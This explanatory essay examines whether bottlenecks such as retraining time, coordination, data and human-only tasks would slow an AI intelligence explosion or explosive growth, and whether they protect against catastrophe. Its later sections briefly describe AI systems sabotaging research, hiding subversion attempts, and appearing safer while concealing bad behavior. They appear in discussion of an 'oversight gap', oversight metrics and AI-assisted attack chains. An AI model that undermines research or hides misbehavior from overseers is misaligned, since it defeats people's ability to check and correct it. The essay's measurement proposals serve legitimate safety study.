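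Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow an explosion once AI does all the research. Suppose that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For better models to arrive twice as often, training must also take half as long. A sixth doubling allows this, because an equally capable model can then be trained with half the compute in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

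That estimate assumes companies have already shortened their runs as research sped up. Forethought's second model assumes instead that full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency in this model becomes infinite. In reality, progress would reach some other limit first.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
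|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times longer in these cases, but progress still accelerates. The delay could be much longer if companies can't shorten a run by using less compute, for example because the run still needs as many sequential steps.

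Companies can also fine-tune a model or build better software around it instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues are unsure how far such methods can go. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that an AI could redesign the software around itself in seconds, while a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. But the fastest feedback loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly.

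Ord also thinks each kind of loop probably has a minimum length. Growth would then speed up as the loops got shorter and settle at a steady rate once they reached that minimum, though that rate could still be very high. If each loop took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 4,096-fold in a year, which would take more than seven years at the current rate of threefold a year.

### Trammell's model of coordination

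Even when experiments can run side by side, someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. A car company can double its output by duplicating its factories, workers and materials, but duplicating a laboratory's work adds almost nothing because it produces the same discovery twice.

The exponent λ in the research equation described earlier allows for some duplicated work. But the equation also assumes that every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage, however large the effort already is. With λ at 0.8, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 63,000 times as fast.

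Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on useful research, in the same form as the law of the minimum:

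useful research effort = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

Parallelization technology covers the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that lets AI agents work in teams. If a company has a million agents but can coordinate only 10,000 of them usefully, the other 990,000 add nothing.

Better technology raises this ceiling, so the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases, which the numbers below illustrate using the research equation with φ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8. Each 1 percent gain in efficiency is assumed to add 1.5 percent to research inputs, because AI gets both cheaper to run and better at research.

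| How fast parallelization technology improves | Gain per 1 percent of efficiency | Total elasticity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | 1.5 percent | 1.4 | Full explosion |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than AI technology as a whole | 1.2 percent | 1.16 | Slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for steady growth | 1 percent | 1 | Possibly faster growth, but no explosion |

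Trammell thinks that research has usually been held back by a shortage of researchers and equipment, not by poor coordination. If so, historical data reveal little about the ceiling that coordination sets. Estimates based on those data can still show that an explosion won't happen, if algorithms have improved more slowly than the research effort behind them has grown. But a favorable estimate isn't enough to show that an explosion will happen.

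AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the limit set by coordination a great deal, but perhaps only once.

Copies of one model also share biases. If ten people each have an independent 50 percent chance of overlooking a good idea, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If ten copies think exactly alike, that chance is still 50 percent. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies might eventually solve this by training copies differently, which could make AI teams more varied than human ones.

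The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem suggest that a large number of agents can usefully work together when a computer can check the answers. The limit may be much lower for open-ended research, where agents have to agree on which results matter.

To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. The agents could, for example, try to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would look for the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then test how much that point moves with better coordination tools. Fixing the time helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. However, NanoGPT trains quickly, so the test would provide little evidence about research that requires waiting months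 for a large model to train.

### Can AI make up for missing data?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company can lack enough data of the kind it already has (quantity), better data such as expert solutions to harder mathematics problems (quality), or examples of skills its data leave out, such as how to operate the machines in a factory (coverage).

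Forethought accepts that these shortages could delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but much less data on how good researchers decide what to try. If models don't apply what they learn to new kinds of work, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

Once AI can do the research, Forethought expects data shortages to slow an explosion but not stop it. It argues that software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, so an explosion driven by better software wouldn't need a growing supply of text. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

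This reply is weaker than it first appears. The usual estimates of software progress measure savings in compute, and Forethought says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. Better data may also account for a large share of the measured progress. Today's models learn from roughly 100,000 to 1 million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Human learning shows that much greater efficiency is possible, but not that AI will discover how to achieve it soon.

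The quality of AI's work becomes harder to improve once AI surpasses the experts it learns from. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. A system that is better than any banker would need examples that no human expert can supply. It could produce some itself by thinking for longer, or by practicing on problems that are easier to check than to solve, but this would take more work and compute than copying experts.

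Forethought also describes a coverage problem, the "paradigm tax". Today's AI understands the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so AI may be worse at research with the replacement than with the transformer. It would have to generate many varied examples or learn to manage with fewer.

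Data problems need not prevent acceleration. In an example from Forethought, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50 percent longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second still takes only a quarter as long as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

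The conclusion depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. If the first step took 50 percent longer but the second took six times as long, both would last six months and progress would not accelerate. This could happen if each generation had to learn things further from its existing data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a related hypothesis, the "Abstraction Barrier", that existing human concepts may limit AI trained mainly on human work.

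One reader of Forethought's essay raised another objection: choosing good experiments in a fast-moving field requires learning from a few recent results, so an explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. In Forethought's account, the explosion itself produces that ability. Forethought replies in part that early AI researchers could make up for learning less efficiently with their numbers, speed and knowledge, while people kept doing the parts of research with the least data.

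### Skills that depend on slow events

The strongest objection is that AI can learn some skills only from slow events in the world. To learn whether a new treatment still prevents relapse after five years, a more efficient learner may need fewer patients, but it has to wait the five years. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about biology.

Forethought expects AI to gather data for most jobs quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have over 300 years of experience per job within four months. That might be enough to learn bookkeeping, but four months of recordings wouldn't show the consequences of a mistake if they took a year to appear. Old records could fill some of the gaps, though not for a treatment nobody has tried.

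Forethought answers that a good learning method works in many fields, even though a model trained in one field often does badly in another. For example, the AlphaZero method learned both chess and Go. This is a good reason to expect AI could learn medicine efficiently once it had the data, but it doesn't make the data arrive sooner.

Companies may also refuse to share what they know, since an AI trained on their data could help their competitors. Forethought suggests exclusive agreements, under which the AI would work only for the company that supplied the data. It admits that distrust, the law and resistance from employees could still cause delays.

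Slow events limit AI research itself less, because a small test of a new training method takes only hours or days.

### Which of these limits could AI relieve?

Coordination is probably the easiest of the three limits to overcome, because agents can write new coordination software and test it on a research problem within days. But finding better ways to coordinate is also research, and progress on it may slow down too. If AI did solve coordination, experiments that have to run one after another could become the next bottleneck.

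Training time would probably fall in stages. In Forethought's example, a company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could use part of it to cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. It could repeat this with each new gain, but much faster chips would take years to design and manufacture.

AI could relieve data shortages within AI research, perhaps in weeks or months, by generating examples and practicing on them. When the data come from events that unfold slowly, AI can only learn more from each observation, search old records or build simulations, and someone still has to check the simulations against the real world.

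Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning, which would let outsiders follow some of these changes. If pre-training fell from three months to three weeks and each new model was still as big an advance, training time would no longer be much protection against an explosion.

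## Would bottlenecks keep economic growth from exploding?

Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the economy must still produce the houses, meals and medical care people want. US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Economists usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth at about ten times that rate, or growth that keeps speeding up until income in their model becomes infinite. Whether AI could cause such growth depends heavily on the work that improves slowly.

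### Baumol's observation

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol explained why work whose productivity grows slowly tends to take up a growing share of an economy. A string quartet still needs four musicians, as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker now produces many times as much. As factory wages rise, concert halls have to raise pay too, or their musicians will leave for better-paid work. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with factory goods.

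Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half make goods, half provide nursing care, and each worker produces one unit a year. People always want one unit of care with each unit of goods. Productivity doubles every ten years in making goods but never rises in nursing.

| Years | Output per factory worker | Share of workers in nursing | Units of each produced | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
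| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50 | |
| 10 | 2 | 67% | 67 | 33% |
| 20 | 4 | 80% | 80 | 20% |
| 30 | 8 | 89% | 89 | 11% |
| 40 | 16 | 94% | 94 | 6% |

If everyone earns the same wage, nursing's share of spending rises just as its share of workers does. Growth fades even though the factories keep improving at the same rate, and output can never more than double. If people would accept extra goods in place of care, growth would slow less, and if goods were a close enough substitute, growth would speed up.

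Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They argued that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth, however good AI becomes at everything else. But they found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the search for new ideas.

Computers have fit Baumol's pattern so far. They have become vastly more powerful, but their share of income has not grown to match. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the share of US business income paid for the use of computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if computing and other inputs are complements. However, the data come from a December 2024 release, so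 they miss most of the recent boom in AI chips.

### How automation produced past growth

Jones and Tonetti divide production into a fixed set of tasks, such as tilling the soil or planting seed on a farm. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. A task is automated when firms switch from people to machines.

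A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business, machines' productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. At that rate, a machine that matched a worker at the switch would be about twice as productive as the worker after 20 years.

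To measure how quickly firms automated, the two economists had ChatGPT list essential tasks and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By those estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti then split up the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain:

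productivity growth = gains from people and other sources + machines' share of income × machines' lead

Between 1950 and 2023, the first term was at most −0.1 percent a year. Machines' share of income averaged 35 percent, so a lead of 3.6 points contributed almost 1.3 points. The total is about 1.2 percent a year, nearly all of it from machines.

If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of this growth would have disappeared, even if machines had kept improving at the same speed. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvements would have added little to growth.

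These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If firms automated at half the speed it reported, the method's lower bound on machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### What if some tasks became free?

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much GDP would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

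Here s is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3, or 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up a third of GDP. Making it free would raise GDP by 19 percent.

That number is very sensitive to σ. GDP would more than triple if σ were 0.75, and would become infinite if σ were 1, the value Davidson and colleagues used for their 13 percent threshold.

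The 19 percent figure also leaves out what the displaced office workers do next. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, those tasks would have twice as many workers. The same kind of calculation then gives a gain of about 48 percent. New buildings and equipment for these workers would raise the gain further.

### Two simulations of the future

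The rest of the paper simulates a feedback loop in which better ideas improve machines, and machines take over more of production and research, which yields more ideas. In the main scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. In the fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by at least 9.5 points a year.

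In the March 2026 version, growth in the main scenario rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is just 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. Jones presented slightly higher figures in a May 2026 talk, where growth rises to 2.3, then 2.6, then 3.0 percent.

The update changed the fastest scenario more. Growth now starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent around 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. The March version had just under 10 percent for 2040. In that version, income became infinite before 2060 unless people always had to do some essential tasks. If they did, growth would eventually drop to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

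Much as in the earlier test for AI research, growth explodes if the total strength of the feedback exceeds 1. The strength is 2.06 in the fastest scenario and 0.95 in the main one, assuming that human tasks dwindle but never fully disappear.

At 0.95, growth doesn't explode, but it approaches 19 percent a year in the very long run. At 0.90 it would approach 9 percent, and slightly above 1 it would explode. The measurements aren't nearly precise enough to tell these values apart. So the model gives good reason to expect a slow start, but very little reason to think growth would stay moderate forever.

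### Is past automation a good guide?

Electricity, engines and computers transformed American life without lifting growth above 2 percent for long. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument, suggests that the economy may have needed inventions of this size just to keep growing at its usual pace, and AI might be the next such invention.

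But earlier machines could each do only a few tasks. A tractor can't learn nursing when the plowing is done. If AI and robots can learn almost any job, they might take over the remaining human tasks much faster than 1.7 percent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as machines' share of income stays steady, automation adds this much to growth:

growth from automation = x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives:

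| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth from automation |
|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 4% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 29% |

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. That would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly twelve times the historical rate. The post also predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030.

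Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades, people will keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030, AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

The evidence for such an early date is thin. It is mainly METR's time horizons and other benchmarks of work done on computers, and the blog assumes these results will carry over to physical work. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading gradually more than 20 years after a 2005 race for them. But those cars came from a long effort to automate one task, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly robots that can learn many tasks will spread.

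Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the broader case for explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). A country can normally double its machines but not its workers, so extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains. If AI could do nearly all work, the economy could build more workers too. Doubling both would double output, and the extra AI researchers would find better methods, so output would more than double. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections, including bottlenecks, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but nobody should be highly confident of it.

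Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines can do everything. The disagreement is mostly about how long the last human tasks will take to automate. Even after those tasks are automated, land, energy or raw materials could become the bottleneck.

### Could people work around the weak links?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) lists several things the model leaves out. For example, the model assumes that new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but businesses would direct research at whatever was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. Rosenberg's history of cotton and machine tools supports this claim about businesses, though the weak tests in drug discovery are a counterexample.

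Jones and Tonetti also assume that either a person or a machine does each task. Coey points out that people and AI often do a task together. If AI lets one nurse look after twice as many patients, nursing is no longer a slowly improving task, even though it still needs a nurse. Coey offers no alternative model, so it isn't clear how much faster growth would be with these changes.

People can also change what they buy. A quartet still needs four players, but a recording lets millions of people hear one performance. Some listeners will always prefer a concert, and the more they insist on live music, the more Baumol's argument applies. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new kinds of products to their model but left this for future research because it made the model much more complicated.

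### Which human work does growth need?

Some jobs could stay human forever without slowing growth. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for unlimited growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Under the exact definition in Bara (2025), *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a task is a bottleneck if unlimited output would require either unlimited amounts of that task or an unlimited rise in the value of doing a little more of it.

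Producing energy is probably a bottleneck. Professional football is probably supplementary, since a country can build more houses and make more medicine without playing more matches. Nursing would be a bottleneck if people would pay ever more for a human nurse as they got richer, but supplementary if they would accept a robot once the price difference was large enough.

Restrepo assumes that AI can do any job given enough compute. The economy then automates all bottleneck work, and output eventually grows in line with compute. People may keep some supplementary work, but their share of total income shrinks toward zero. Skeptics therefore have to show that growth needs the jobs people will always do, not just that such jobs exist.

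Bara argues that physical work could remain a bottleneck for a long time because automating it takes so much compute. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. AI takes over the cognitive work after about 12 years and the physical work after 92.

The 80-year gap comes mostly from the assumption that compute grows by 22 percent a year. If compute tripled each year, about as fast as the stock of AI chips has grown recently, a 10-million-fold increase would take about 15 years, though nobody knows whether chip production could grow that fast for so long. Bara's figures for the cost of physical work are very rough.

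### How automation changes the remaining work

Gans and Goldfarb's model of O-ring automation, described earlier, helps explain why the last tasks in a job may be the hardest to automate. Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the product depends on the four qualities multiplied together. A machine can do any of the tasks as well as the worker does in ten hours.

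If the machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the other three and the product becomes 2.4 times as valuable. If it takes over two or three, the product becomes four times as valuable. But if the machine does all four, the value falls back to its original level. The firm saves the worker's wages but loses the extra quality, so it may keep the worker until machines get much better. Extra time adds less value in real jobs, but the same effect can appear in a weaker form.

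Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's pay. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans. For growth, this means partial automation can bring large gains while people remain essential, and a job can look almost fully automated for years before its last tasks are automated.

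### What the economy shows so far

According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), US output per hour worked grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 percent a year afterward. Harvard economist Jason Furman puts the average since late 2019 at 2.1 percent, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of that growth in total, or less than 0.1 points a year. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

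By the formula above, an extra percentage point of growth would require machines to take over about 2.4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7. Even a fairly small lasting change in the pace of automation would therefore show up in growth statistics.

Most of AI's visible effect on the economy so far comes from spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model in November to estimate that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect was small because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom raised the estimate to about 0.6 percent. Both figures measure how much larger the economy is, not how much faster it grows each year, and neither includes any productivity gains from AI. Furman sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

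Economists also disagree about what caused the recent rise in productivity growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, attributes the rise mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told 冯 that he sees no AI miracle in the data for 2024 and 2025, and that total factor productivity fell in 2026. But Imas sees the first gains from AI in revised figures from early 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Ma (2026) reports a similar view in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

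Slow growth so far doesn't show which side is right, because both sides expect it at this stage. Jones and Tonetti's main scenario can end in explosive growth, near-stagnation or something in between, and all three paths look the same for the first 75 years. People who expect an explosion think it will come once AI can do nearly all work, including physical work, which it can't yet do.

Companies also need time to learn how to use AI. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Furman estimates that perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to get large gains from it, while some others have become less productive because their staff spend so much time experimenting.

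The data count against the dates in the fastest scenario. That simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.7 percent, and the US economy has grown far more slowly. The economy could still follow such a path, but if it started in 2027, growth would reach 13 percent around 2047 instead of 2040.

The share of income that goes to computers could provide an earlier sign than GDP. If computing remains a complement to human work, its share should keep falling as it gets cheaper. If AI turns computing into a substitute for workers in most jobs, the share should rise. An investment boom could also raise it for a few years, so only a lasting increase would be strong evidence of substitution.

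## Do bottlenecks protect against catastrophe?

Bottlenecks might hold back disasters as well as economic growth. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe usually needs expertise, money, materials and time, and AI helps with some of these far more than with others. If lacking any one of them is enough to stop the attempt, much better AI might make the world only slightly more dangerous.

### Building and breaking

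Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may make its dangers arrive sooner. Growth speeds up only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late, while someone who wants to do damage may need to break only one. For example, an AI that was superhuman at software engineering might do little for the economy's other slow tasks, but a malicious user could still do great harm by using it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

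In the CES function described earlier, this asymmetry depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ). Suppose an economy has two equally weighted inputs and an output of 1. The table shows the new output if one input becomes ten times as plentiful, or if a disaster destroys nine-tenths of it.

| σ | Output with ten times as much of one input | Output with a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
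| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.43 |

With σ at 0.5, the gain less than doubles output, while the loss cuts it by 82 percent. Evidence that inputs are strong complements therefore suggests that explosive growth is less likely but that sabotage would do more damage. Spare capacity can limit the damage. For example, a hospital with a backup generator can keep working when it loses its power supply. People also find more substitutes over time, so the same loss does less damage if it happens slowly.

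Defenders have a similar problem when they have many things to protect. Suppose a company has 50 computer systems, and an attacker has an independent 2 percent chance of getting into each. The attacker then has a 64 percent chance of getting into at least one. If AI doubles the chance per system to 4 percent, the overall chance rises to 87 percent. To bring it back to 64 percent, the company would have to make 25 of its systems perfectly secure. But defenders can use AI too, and if it helps them cut the chance per system to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to about 40 percent.

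### Attackers also need many steps

Getting past one bottleneck is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. If an attack takes five steps and each has an independent 50 percent chance of success, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. An AI that made two of the steps certain would raise that to 12.5 percent, so most attempts would still fail.

Bottlenecks protect people less when many attackers try, because only one has to succeed, as with the agents that searched for a mathematical proof. If a thousand people independently try a plan that works once in a thousand attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds.

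*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is one of the few direct tests of how AI affects such a chain. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together stood in for a more dangerous project.

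Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 percent). These successes were too few to rule out that AI had halved or doubled the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit.

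If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at each step, a project with three such steps becomes about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The trial also tested mid-2025 models on beginners, so it is weak evidence about newer models and about people who already have most of the skills and need help with only one part.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for the steps where AI would help attackers most. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attack patterns. They then asked which stages of each pattern require the most time, skill or money, and whether AI could reduce those requirements.

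Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of expert work, of which 5 go to one stage and 80 to another. Making the first stage ten times faster saves only 4.5 hours, but making the second twice as fast saves 40. A model can therefore score well on a test of hacking skills and still save attackers little time, while a modest improvement at one long stage can save them a lot. Saving labor also makes attacks cheaper, so some that used to cost more than they could earn may become worthwhile, and the number of attempts can rise.

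The researchers also built a set of 50 challenges and concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely to give attackers a breakthrough on their own. That conclusion is now out of date, but the method still works, and anyone can repeat it with a newer model. Defenders can use the results to decide which stages of an attack to keep difficult.

### Why a calm record is weak evidence of safety

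When every part of a project is necessary, progress on most of the parts can have almost no visible effect. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and an untrained person has a 10 percent chance of completing each one. Each new AI model then raises the chance to 90 percent for one more step.

| Steps AI has improved | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
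| 0 | 0.001% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.009% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.08% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 7% | 3 |
| 5 | 59% | 30 |

Each improvement makes success nine times as likely. But someone who counted successes among 50 attempts would probably see none until AI had improved four of the five steps. The fifth improvement raises the expected number of successes from 3 to 30. The steps can be improved in any order, so even an advance that looks modest can have a large effect if it improves the last remaining step.

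A record without catastrophes would therefore look much the same whether the danger was far away or one improvement away. It does show that something besides AI's existing abilities was also missing. Testing each step separately is more useful. In this example, it would reveal the first improvement immediately, long before anyone completed the project.

The missing part may be a person with both the knowledge and the desire to cause a catastrophe, rather than a technical skill. People who have one rarely have the other. If AI supplies the knowledge, the number of people with both could grow quickly even though nobody's intentions have changed.

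METR reached a related conclusion about AI systems in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. If METR is right, the main bottleneck was capability, which AI companies are working hard to increase.

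AI research may also have shown a threshold effect recently. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, measured before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen roughly seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year.

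One possible explanation is that AI has sped up the research. A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests another. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods. Once it solved the problem, it could use two years of improvements at once, on much more compute than before. The post's author does not claim to know this, and the published losses are not enough to show whether it is true. But if it is, OpenAI's slow progress before 2026 was a poor guide to how much it would improve once the problem was solved.

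### When human review becomes the bottleneck

At an AI company, human review is one of the steps between an idea and a new model. Suppose engineers write 100 changes to the company's code each week and reviewers can check 120 carefully. If AI raises the number of changes to 800, the company can limit itself to 120 changes a week, have AI do much of the reviewing, or review less.

A company can use code without reviewing it, whereas a restaurant can't serve more meat than its grill can cook. Review therefore limits output only as long as managers insist on it, and competition gives them a reason to skip it.

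Suppose 2 percent of changes contain a serious flaw, and careful review catches 80 percent of those flaws. At 100 changes a week, about one flaw gets through every two and a half weeks. If the company accepts all 800 changes but still reviews only 120, about 14 get through every week. Output has grown eightfold, but the number of missed flaws has grown about 35-fold. To get back to one missed flaw every two and a half weeks, the company would have to review all 800 changes and catch 97.5 percent of the flaws.

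AI reviewers could make this possible because they can read every change without getting tired. But in the test described earlier, Anthropic's automated review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may also repeat its misunderstanding when it reviews.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it. Automation could narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results, and AI agents leave detailed records of their work. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept.

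Automation could also widen the gap. Agents produce more work to check, and a company may employ fewer people to check it. People who no longer do the research themselves may lose the detailed knowledge needed to notice errors. If each new model is a bigger advance than the last, a mistake in approving it also matters more.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to find out which effects are winning. Six of them bear most directly on review:

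| Metric | What a company would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight | How often its checks catch a model that researchers have told to sabotage the work | The test may not resemble normal work |
| High-stakes decisions | What part AI played in decisions such as starting a training run or releasing a model | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend writing code, directing AI and reviewing its work | Hours don't show how careful a review was |
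| Defects | How much of AI's work turns out to be faulty, and how closely people had reviewed it | Some faults surface late or never |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to undermine real research, and how serious each case is | AI may hide its attempts |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take without human approval | Every team has to keep its list current |

The other eight cover AI's performance on research tasks, its performance compared with people and mixed teams, tests for misaligned behavior, gains in compute efficiency, staff surveys, the number of researchers, how a company divides its compute, and compute's share of research spending.

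No single metric is enough. A company whose researchers spend less time on review may have better tools, or it may be cutting corners. Its defect rate would help distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while more of its work proved faulty.

The defect record measures the gap most directly, but it takes the most effort to collect, and companies may not want to publish evidence of their mistakes. The paper therefore suggests that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

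Safety research could become a bottleneck. Researchers can measure whether a model solves more programming tasks, but it is harder to tell whether the model has become safer or only better at hiding bad behavior. If AI speeds up the work that is easier to measure, capabilities may improve faster than the methods for controlling them. Companies could detect this by comparing how much AI helps their safety teams with how much it helps their capabilities teams.

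### Does slowing one part slow the whole?

A company that needs more time for safety work can delay its next model. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. No safety incident prompted the delay.

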